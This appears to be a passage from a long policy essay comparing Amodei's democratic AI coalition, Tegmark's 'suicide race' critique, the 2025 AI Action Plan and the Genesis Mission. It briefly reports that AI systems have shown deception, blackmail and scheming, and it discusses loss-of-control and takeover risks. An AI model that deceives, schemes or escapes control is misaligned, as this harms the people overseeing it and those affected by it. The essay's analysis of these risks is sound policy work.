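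The coalition was less prominent still in the recommendations for the AI Action Plan that Anthropic (2025) sent the White House in March. The company supported strengthening "America's dominance and leadership" in AI, and it grouped its requests under American security and American prosperity. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and it wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Some countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more powerful H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic suggested lowering that limit. The role of allies was mainly to help American agencies watch what adversaries were building. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) defended chip controls as a way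 to keep that advantage.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to use the word "dominance" when writing to an administration that had made it an official goal, so the word is weak evidence of what Amodei believed. The company's requests are better evidence. They would have widened an American lead, and in them Anthropic treated other countries mostly as places where chips might leak. Someone who knew Anthropic's policy only from its spring 2025 submissions could reasonably have taken it for a cautious version of the dominance agenda. When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission, but still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards.

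On safety, the March submission asked the government to keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models. It said developers should have to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged. This was a promise to support a testing requirement later, so the strategy still had no safety condition.

### The conditions Amodei added in 2026

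In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much darker essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace". In it he says, for the first time in these texts, that democracies should use part of their lead to build powerful AI more carefully. He argues that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years, which would let democracies take this extra care and still finish comfortably ahead. He thinks chip controls can provide a few years at most, because after that China will make its own chips.

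This fits badly with the argument from a year earlier. In that argument, a short lead became a long one because AI built better AI, which is also the process that people are most likely to lose control of. A coalition that slows down for safety gives up some of the acceleration that was supposed to make its lead last. Amodei could answer that a moderate delay leaves room for both safety and a lasting lead. That depends on how many years the controls gain, and his only estimate is "a few".

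The mid-2026 essay adds a safety condition. Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. He says he held back in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what to test for, and a bad law would have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind when Claude Mythos Preview showed how serious the cyber risks had become.

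The coalition also returns, in more detail than in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and spread benefits faster, for example by harmonizing drug approvals. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

Amodei contrasts this with the instinct to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", which treats AI as a product to sell abroad, like telecoms equipment. In January he had attacked the idea more sharply, writing that selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party to spread American technology was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The comparison is unfair to exports in general, since a data center in a friendly country does not arm an enemy, but it shows how the two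 strategies differ. An exporter wants as many customers as possible, whereas Amodei's coalition seeks members and would turn away buyers who did not meet its conditions.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, calls the race to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose badly if either one finishes. He distinguishes this from an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects both sides to lose because he believes companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

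He argues that most safety work on language models trains them not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He adds that the first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He would not believe a company that said it was keeping its plan secret from competitors, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AI to be under control.

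His argument holds even if control is possible. If AGI comes before the means to control it, the entente fails even if every member has excellent motives, because it would only have decided which country built the system that took over.

Amodei accepts that the danger is real. Corr reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei writes that AI systems are unpredictable and that researchers have already seen behaviors such as deception, blackmail and scheming. But he denies that theory alone can show that an AI takeover is inevitable or even probable, and he thinks people who do not build AI systems tend to put too much trust in neat arguments about them.

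His second reply is that stopping is not an option. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stops, others will build it almost as fast. If all the democracies stop, the autocracies will continue, and nobody can make them stop. Tegmark has since described a camp of AI safety researchers who reason similarly that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side should build it.

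The second reply, that powerful AI will be built anyway, supports racing only if the coalition would build it more safely than its rivals. If nobody could control the system, hurrying would only bring the disaster forward. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on the buffer and on whether democracies would really use it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long critique of Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that there would be much of a pause. He expects a "country of geniuses" to start improving itself at once, so he thinks reasoning about what it would do over several years comes too late.

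Tegmark would rather countries pursue "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Governments would set safety standards as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to show quantitatively that they meet them. His example is jet engines, which have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. AGI would not be allowed until someone could offer that kind of guarantee. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow.

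This approach needs no treaty at the start, but both governments would have to believe that AGI was uncontrollable. If one thought the risk was small, it would see the other's restraint as an opportunity. The approach also depends heavily on Tegmark's definition, and "build only what you can control" is good advice that leaves open how to tell what you can control.

By 2026, Amodei and Tegmark were closer than their rhetoric suggests, since Amodei now wanted inspections modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, covering four subjects, including loss of control. They still differ mainly over the burden of proof. Tegmark wants a developer to show that a system is safe before building it, while Amodei would let the government block the release of a finished model if a tester found unacceptable risks.

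### Whether it provokes China

Tegmark also claims that an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race in response, with both sides cutting corners on safety. Katzke and Futerman's objection to The Project also applies here, and Amodei has even published approximate dates for the unipolar world that China would want to prevent.

Amodei answers that China will pursue powerful AI anyway. He likewise thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry whether or not Americans sell to it. This is plausible, but it explains only why China would want the technology. American policy could still affect how fast China would go, how much risk it would accept and whether it would talk.

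Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. A government could restrict chips on ordinary security grounds without invoking an "eternal 1991". That would not fully reassure Beijing, but it would leave some room for negotiation.

### When the leading democracy turns on its citizens

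The seventh premise attracted criticism early. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* responded to the DeepSeek essay by arguing that an American AI dystopia might be preferable to a Chinese one, but that these "aren't really the only choices".

A year later, Amodei took seriously the risk that democracies might use AI to seize power. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors who might do this, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies and other autocracies with large data centers. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears that rulers with AI would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. He compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

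His rule is that democracies may use AI for defense in any way that does not make them more like their autocratic enemies. He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as always illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because countries like Ukraine may need them to survive. By mid-2026 he was also proposing a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to bulk analysis of personal data that the government buys from companies. Under his proposals, anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's, and judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons.

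Suppose the coalition's leading member elects a government that records conversations in public places, has AI transcribe them, and compiles a list of people who sound disloyal. The recording is Amodei's own example, and he thinks it would probably be constitutional in the United States. Under the 2024 version of the entente, nothing would happen in response, because the country still holds elections and is therefore still a democracy. The coalition's lead also means that no outside power can match the AI the country is using on its citizens.

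Under the 2026 version, the country has broken a condition of membership. But Amodei leaves each member "full authority over its own affairs", and he names nobody who would judge a violation or expel the offender. The other members could cut off chips to a small country, but expelling the United States would mean expelling most of the companies that build frontier models. They would have some leverage, since a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Using that leverage would slow the coalition's leader while China caught up, so the more the allies fear China, the harder it would be for them to discipline the United States.

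The remaining protection is domestic and comes from courts, voters and laws. Amodei's proposals would help, but a country's own legislature would have to pass them, preferably before its government wanted the powers they forbid. A company could also refuse to supply the tools, which was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The safeguards could therefore work as an entry requirement for new and minor members, but they amount to advice for the United States.

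### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic stands to gain from much of this. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and because Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, the lost sales fall on companies like Nvidia. In March 2025, Anthropic also urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, which would create a very large market for companies that sell AI. Tegmark hinted that the argument for "scaling quickly" might come from a wish to avoid regulation, and mentioned the tobacco and oil industries, but did not pursue the point.

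By 2026 Amodei was asking for regulation, which made it easier for critics to suspect him of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. He points out that the transparency laws Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The testing proposal would also exempt most small companies, because it applies only above a compute threshold. But it would still cover a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to worry about.

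Amodei's broader answer is that Anthropic says what it believes even when the government disagrees. He writes that people warned him this could bring unfavorable treatment, but the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it was doing so. That rise shows that speaking out had not ruined Anthropic and, if anything, suggests that it was not a sacrifice. The 2026 proposal is better evidence of good faith, since it would give the government power to block Anthropic's own models. However, Anthropic wrote the proposal, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" to promote it.

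## What the AI Action Plan meant by dominance

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both measure an advantage in AI by how long a rival would need to catch up. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) measures it by size instead. The plan does not formally define dominance, but its second sentence comes close, saying that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

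Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They don't define "ecosystem". A later passage on exports lists hardware, models, software, applications and standards as the "full AI technology stack", which is probably close to what they meant.

### Being largest and being ahead

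Dominance in the Action Plan's sense depends on how widely the world uses American AI, while Aschenbrenner's lead is the time by which the United States is ahead of its rivals in capability. If American companies supplied the chips and models for 80 percent of the world's offices, the United States would be dominant, but it would have almost no lead if a Chinese laboratory matched every new American model within a month. The United States could also have an enormous lead with hardly any ecosystem, if a guarded American laboratory built superintelligence two years before anyone else and sold it to nobody.

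Enlarging the American AI ecosystem can conflict with protecting the American lead. Selling chips abroad or publishing a model's weights enlarges the ecosystem but may also help a rival catch up. Keeping the best model secret protects the lead but loses customers.

A pause would also affect the two measures differently. Six months of waiting would use up six months of lead but might reduce market share very little, because a hospital that runs on American software will not replace it in half a year. A large ecosystem could therefore limit the commercial losses from a pause, but that would not help if the rival used those six months to build something that could win a war. The plan does not discuss pausing in terms of either measure.

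The White House also wanted capability. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and for leadership in using them. But it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as the bottleneck, and the government's online summary adds that growth and jobs ultimately come from the uses of technology. This is close to the RAND view that the real contest is to spread AI through the country. The size of the ecosystem is a sensible thing to measure if AI turns out to be like electricity, but market share hardly matters if AI turns out to be like the atomic bomb.

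The plan mostly doesn't explain how a large ecosystem would produce standards or military benefits. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a proposal-by-proposal review, Mowshowitz calls the emphasis on setting standards "rather bizarre". The plan's only hint of an explanation is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, presumably because many people would build on them. Its comparison with the space race doesn't help, because that race had a finish line, whereas a country has to keep its market share every year.

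The AI Action Plan treats the American advantage as a lead in time only in its passage on testing models. There it says that dangers in American frontier models are a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future". So the officials expected rivals to catch up fairly soon and wanted to use the time before then as a warning period, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to use it to slow down and make the systems safe.

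### What the two authors would have recognized

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar is the closest to Aschenbrenner's views. He argued that power, more than chips, would limit the largest training clusters, that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that environmental review holds up American projects. The White House raises the same concerns about China's grid and American permitting, and proposes exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land. Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts of new power, about 4 percent of US grid capacity according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, but the plan sets no such target. Mowshowitz points out that the plan's list of new energy sources (geothermal, fission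 and fusion) leaves out solar and wind, which is odd given that the government says it is short of electricity.

On security, the resemblance is strong at first sight. The plan calls for data centers for military and intelligence use that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and Aschenbrenner had the same attackers in mind. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* proposes airgapped data centers (ones with no connection to outside networks), guarded like the most secure military bases, both for training models and for running finished ones. It cites a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds down to single digits.

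The AI Action Plan's high-security data centers are for running AI on the government's secrets. To protect the companies that train the models from hackers and insiders, the plan recommends that agencies "collaborate" with them. A model's weights could therefore be secure in a Pentagon data center but still be stolen from the company's less secure servers. Industry would help write the new security standards, but companies would not have to adopt them.

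Two smaller recommendations also sound like The Project. Intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, would gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies that gave it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to use every available chip to build superintelligence, whereas the Pentagon would use this access to run AI it already had during a major conflict.

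The third pillar resembled Amodei's strategy. The White House wanted to turn America's advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while denying advanced computing to adversaries. It proposed checking where exported chips were located and adding controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since existing controls mostly covered the complete machines.

The alliance has less in common with earlier proposals. It is open to "all countries willing to join", with no requirement that they be democracies, and joining mostly means buying American technology. Members are also expected to adopt American export controls. If they sell China what the United States has stopped selling, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Amodei proposed coercion only for adversaries, while the Action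 Plan directs some of it at allies.

### Private leadership and open weights

The White House says the government's job is to create the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". This contradicts the central feature of The Project, which is that the government is in charge, but it is consistent with Amodei's entente, which left the companies private.

The plan also departs from Aschenbrenner by supporting open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and modify. The White House argues that startups can use these models without depending on one supplier, businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value". The plan says the decision to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should provide a supportive environment.

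In a footnote to *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that publishing everything would give the Chinese Communist Party free access to American superintelligence, and that China could then build more computing power and take fewer precautions. He accepted open models that lag a couple of years behind the frontier, because they spread the technology's benefits. He and the White House could therefore have agreed about most of the open models that existed in 2025. But the plan doesn't restrict open models by age or ability, so nothing in it would stop a company from publishing a model able to automate AI research.

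The best argument for the White House's position is that China was already strong in open models, so if American companies published none, much of the world would build on Chinese ones. This is persuasive if the aim is to have the largest ecosystem, but much less so if the aim is to stay two years ahead. Mowshowitz makes a narrower objection to the plan's goal of open models "founded on American values," arguing that anyone can train the values out once the weights are public.

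Official attitudes later changed, and Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials "flirting with restrictions on open source". According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly argued that open models are inherently unsafe, while Nvidia has led other companies in forming an alliance to defend them. Both companies have a financial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones.

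### The safety passages

The plan does not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". Where it mentions a model's alignment, the word refers to agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Anthropic had told the White House in March that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the plan contains no forecast of that kind.

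The AI Action Plan acknowledges that people understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It says this matters because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The introduction also includes a commitment to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", a phrase broad enough to cover loss of control, but the rest of the text does not elaborate on it.

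These are the main safety recommendations:

| Subject | What the plan recommends | What must follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon to test AI systems | Nothing stated |
| American frontier models | CAISI evaluates national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, "in partnership with" developers | Nothing stated |
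| Adversaries' models | CAISI looks for backdoors and other malicious behavior | Nothing stated |
| AI failures | Agencies add AI to their plans for responding to incidents | A response after the event |
| Dangerous DNA orders | Federally funded research institutions must use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers | Enforcement against institutions that use other suppliers |

The Action Plan supports safety work but imposes no safety conditions on AI development. It funds some of the research that people worried about losing control of AI most want, and it keeps CAISI, a government body that can test for biological and cyber risks. But no recommendation makes training or releasing a model depend on test results. The plan would not require a developer to let CAISI test a new model before release, or to wait if CAISI found that the model could guide an amateur through making a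 pathogen.

A few passages come close to setting a safety condition for AI systems. Under the plan, regulators should "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which could one day support such a condition in a field like medicine. Export packages must meet American security requirements, and the chip controls are based on where the chips go, but neither rule depends on how dangerous a particular AI system is. The DNA rule is an enforceable restriction, but it applies to laboratories that order DNA, whatever AI they use.

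The plan's clearest requirement for frontier developers is political neutrality. Under the plan, the government should buy large language models only from companies that keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". A company could therefore lose a federal contract over ideological bias in its model, but the plan attaches no such penalty to a failed biosecurity test. The penalty may have little effect, since Mowshowitz notes that the executive order implementing this recommendation lets companies comply with its neutrality principle largely by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions.

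The plan binds almost no one outside the government. Its proposals are "recommended policy actions" for agencies, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The government's *AI Action Plan* page lists three executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan was released, on exports, data center permits and "woke AI". None of them dealt with interpretability research, frontier testing or DNA screening. The plan also did not replace the reporting duty that Trump had revoked in January. Federal agencies would collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects but rely on American developers to volunteer information about domestic ones.

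States could still impose their own safety conditions, but under the plan they risked losing some federal AI funding. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds for AI, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent" laws, but did not say which laws counted as prudent. The Senate had recently rejected a stronger measure, a moratorium on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1, as Amodei recalls in *Statement from Dario Amodei on American AI Leadership*. Trump still called for a single federal standard at the plan's launch, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

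### Better than its rhetoric

Mowshowitz had expected the AI Action Plan to do net harm but concluded that it would help. He tried to ignore its political potshots and liked most of its proposals, including interpretability research, testing by CAISI and enforcement of chip controls. He noted, though, that it opens in "Full Racing Mindset", and he thought it was trying to prepare for AGI "without explaining that it is doing this". He thought the plan could please both people who worry about AI and people who don't, because the first group cares mostly about actions and many in the second care mostly about vibes.

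In July 2025, an official who wanted money for research on controlling AI had a better chance if he called it a way to make weapons reliable. But that framing affects what the government does next. A program meant to make AI usable in combat has succeeded once the Pentagon is willing to use the system, and a system can reach that point long before anyone could trust it to do AI research unsupervised. Mowshowitz himself complains that many provisions have little force. He asks how CAISI will manage to test models before their release, and what the government will do if it finds a problem.

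Anthropic was also encouraged by the plan. It called the emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and praised the research on interpretability and control. It also repeated its request for transparency standards and objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Anthropic had a good deal to gain. Nine days earlier the Pentagon had announced the company's contract, and the plan proposed giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them.

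Businesses liked the deregulation. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects their endorsements, including one from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who admired the plan's "clear" mission to win the race by removing roadblocks. In *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the free-market R Street Institute welcomed the plan as a break with the Biden administration's "fear-based" approach.

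Congressional Democrats objected to the "absence of regulatory structure" and warned of a "wild west" in which companies could release models with no accountability. Their statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, mentions artificial general intelligence, which the plan never does. They were right about the missing structure, but the "wild west" was not new, since the Biden order had let companies release whatever they liked as long as they reported on it. Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, thought the plan had some good ideas but failed to take seriously what Sacks himself had called a "potential successor species". Stewart contrasted it with the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the crash program for coronavirus vaccines. The comparison is a fair way to judge urgency, and the plan's safety recommendations, which include a hackathon and meetings at least twice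 a year, show much less of it than either program did.

### One year later

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, recorded the status of the plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It counted only progress that an outsider could verify from public evidence.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
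| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Recommendations in the last group have not necessarily failed, because outsiders can hardly check some of them, such as how much intelligence the government gathers on foreign AI laboratories. The "completed" group may overstate progress, because the Wilson Center counts a recommendation as completed when an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a program. It acknowledges that this favors tasks an agency can finish by publishing something. The audit also gives every recommendation the same weight, so convening a meeting counts as much as rebuilding the grid.

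The plan had still achieved little by its own standard of dominance. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its program to export American AI but had not publicly named a winner. Agencies had chosen federal sites for data centers and brought two projects into a federal program meant to speed up permits, but the audit found no completed data center, no new power supply and no measurable cut in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. The Wilson Center blames the general difficulty of building in America more than it blames the administration. It does not try to measure whether the American ecosystem grew relative to China's, which was the plan's aim.

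The government had made formal progress on security. Its standards institute had published a first draft on threats to AI data centers, with basic recommendations, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons had opened its first cloud service for secret data. CAISI was publishing evaluations, and all those named in the audit concern Chinese models. According to the audit, public records do not show whether any agency had used the results to make a decision.

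The strongest safety recommendation, on DNA screening, had made little visible progress. The White House had wanted enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. A year later, the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule requiring enforcement, and the 2024 framework still in use relied on suppliers to attest that they were screening their orders.

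## The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project comparison

The AI Action Plan proposed better datasets and more investment in AI for science. In November 2025, Trump turned those proposals into a program with deadlines, the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the program, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison covers only urgency and ambition, which a program can have without putting the government in command of an industry.

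The two programs are also linked through the Department of Energy, which traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The order describes the wartime project as a critical basis for the department's laboratories. Officials also cite Apollo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called Genesis the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

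### What the order sets up

The main product is a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The energy secretary must build it from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the government's scientific datasets. Researchers would use these to train scientific foundation models, which are large models of subjects such as proteins or materials that scientists can adapt to many tasks. They would also build AI agents that carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent might propose a new alloy, simulate it, have a robotic laboratory make a sample, and use the result to choose the next alloy.

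The order gave the energy secretary five deadlines to meet before the first annual report:

| Days | Date in 2026 | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23 | Propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | Identify the computing power available from the government and industry |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
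| 240 | July 22 | Review robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 | August 21 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The secretary's authority covers the Energy Department's resources, Kratsios coordinates the other agencies, and companies take part by agreement. The order does not merge AI developers or let an official decide which model OpenAI or Anthropic trains next, so it lacks the central feature of Aschenbrenner's Project. It also provides no money, and every part of it depends on congressional appropriations.

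The order sets fairly strict security requirements, including the "highest standards of vetting" for users and rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. It has no rules on alignment, meaning whether the AI systems do what people intend. For example, the department must vet a scientist who starts an AI agent in a robotic biology laboratory and protect the data the agent uses, but nobody has to test beforehand whether the agent might pursue dangerous experiments that nobody asked for. Existing biosafety law would still apply, and the 240-day review was supposed to consider what technical and operational standards such laboratories need. That review is the closest the order comes to a safety requirement, but the order doesn't require any work to wait for its findings.

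### The first year

The department started with 26 challenges and had 33 by November 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 of them, including finding the causes of childhood cancer, planning the electricity grid, searching 150 petabytes of space data for discoveries, and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. Another would use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. None of the 18 is about building a more capable general-purpose AI or learning to control one.

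The department showed the platform in Washington on July 22, a month before the 270-day deadline. Some attendees were slightly disappointed to see a pre-recorded video after several delays, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed users choosing a commercial AI model and getting immediate access, without waiting for the government to buy it. The department also announced 278 research teams that would get access to the platform, so most of its intended users had not yet tried it.

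A video is weak evidence that a computing system works. Better evidence came in June, when the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear warheads, announced an experimental flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. Its engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. NNSA (2026) called this the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The order only told the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the department probably met the deadline by that standard. The platform's contribution to Aires Tide is less clear, because supercomputers and 3D printing could have saved much of the time without it.

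The first annual report was due to the president on November 24, 2026, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it. That day the Department of Energy released a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), which summarizes the year as 297 projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in contributions from partners and a new supercomputer. The annual report is also supposed to cover "measurable scientific advances." Most of the projects were only a few months old, so it would be unfair to expect many advances, but counts of projects and institutions can't show whether Genesis is on course to meet its main goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade.

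By the fall of 2026, the Department of Energy had also started writing "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the order uses "AI", but the program's purpose had not changed. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for things like models of RNA structure that could help scientists engineer hardier crops, and software for designing microchips that survive radiation. The new term might still lead readers of Aschenbrenner to conclude, wrongly, that Genesis had turned into The Project.

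### Who pays

Genesis had no budget of its own in its first year. The House Science Committee's figures show no 2026 appropriation for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis. Its funding had to come from existing programs, such as the $1.1 billion that Congress gave the department's Office of Science for advanced computing research.

For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the new office, mostly, it seems, to build supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories and update equipment. It also proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) says the $1.2 billion would have come from unspent infrastructure funds, while the House Science Committee describes it as money moved from the Office of Science. Either way, the department's total for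 science would have barely grown. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its funding, although several of the Genesis challenges are in biology. Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission.

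Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The House committee left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science more than the White House had asked for. In November, a Senate committee's draft proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil told Wilkinson, "we are limited by funding".

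The department has spread what it has thinly. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for research on 21 challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The July awards came to $250 million, of which a single nuclear energy project got $60 million over three years. In October the department announced another 12 large awards worth $159 million. (The July and October sums add up to more than $293 million, so either they overlap or the department found more money.)

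Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but this includes grants as well as existing assets such as datasets and research facilities. The White House did not say how much of the total was new or over how many years agencies would spend it.

Companies and foundations had pledged $800 million by July and $2.5 billion by November. The first 24 organizations to sign collaboration agreements included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies with Pentagon contracts. By November the consortium had about 70 members. When the Department of Energy (2026) announced the first $800 million, it said the contributions consist of computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding, but it did not break the total down by company.

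A company that pledges laboratories $100 million in computing credits, valued at its usual prices for model access, may spend much less than if it had pledged cash, and the scientists who build their work around its models may become paying customers. The companies keep their frontier models, and the order leaves the department to write the rules on who owns and may sell what these partnerships produce.

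### The comparison in numbers

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, about one in every 500 Americans at work or in uniform. In its most expensive year it cost about 0.4 percent of GDP, the figure Aschenbrenner cites. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the same share would be $120 billion a year.

Private spending on AI is another yardstick. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and OpenAI's spending has grown substantially since.

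| Spending | Amount | Share of the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $0.9 billion in 1944 dollars | 0.4% |
| Genesis, Senate draft for 2027 | $468 million | 0.0016% |
| Genesis, White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Genesis, if all federal and company pledges were new and spent in one year | $7.5 billion | 0.025% |
| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | About $7 billion | 0.02% |

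As a share of the economy, the White House's request was a hundredth the size of the Manhattan Project, and the Senate committee proposed less than half of that request. Even the very generous total in the fourth row is about a sixteenth of the Manhattan Project's share.

New spending understates what Genesis can draw on, because it starts with laboratories and supercomputers that earlier Congresses paid for, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build whole towns. But Congress gave the entire Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons work, only about $49 billion for 2026. That is 0.16 percent of GDP, less than half the Manhattan Project's share.

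The staff figures support the same conclusion. The Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that Genesis would draw on the expertise of about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. That is about one in every 4,000 American workers, and most of them already had other jobs.

The urgency is also hard to believe because the White House's budget request included an extra $7.1 billion for nuclear weapons activities, almost six times what it included for the Genesis office. The ambition is easier to defend, since doubling the output of American science would be an extraordinary achievement and, at the requested funding, an unusually cheap one.

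### A first step or a different kind of thing

The best case for seeing Genesis as a first step starts with the fact that the bomb project also began small. Two years before the full effort began, Enrico Fermi was waiting for about $6,000. By 2030, the Genesis of 2026 might look equally modest. The government is also acquiring much of what a national project would need: working relationships with the leading developers, experience of running large AI systems securely, and a single platform for laboratories that already handle nuclear secrets. ExecutiveGov reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration will develop classified AI. If a frightened president wanted to bring a few hundred AI researchers to a guarded site, the national laboratories would be an obvious choice. The order also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and agents that automate chemistry research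 could lead to agents that automate AI research.

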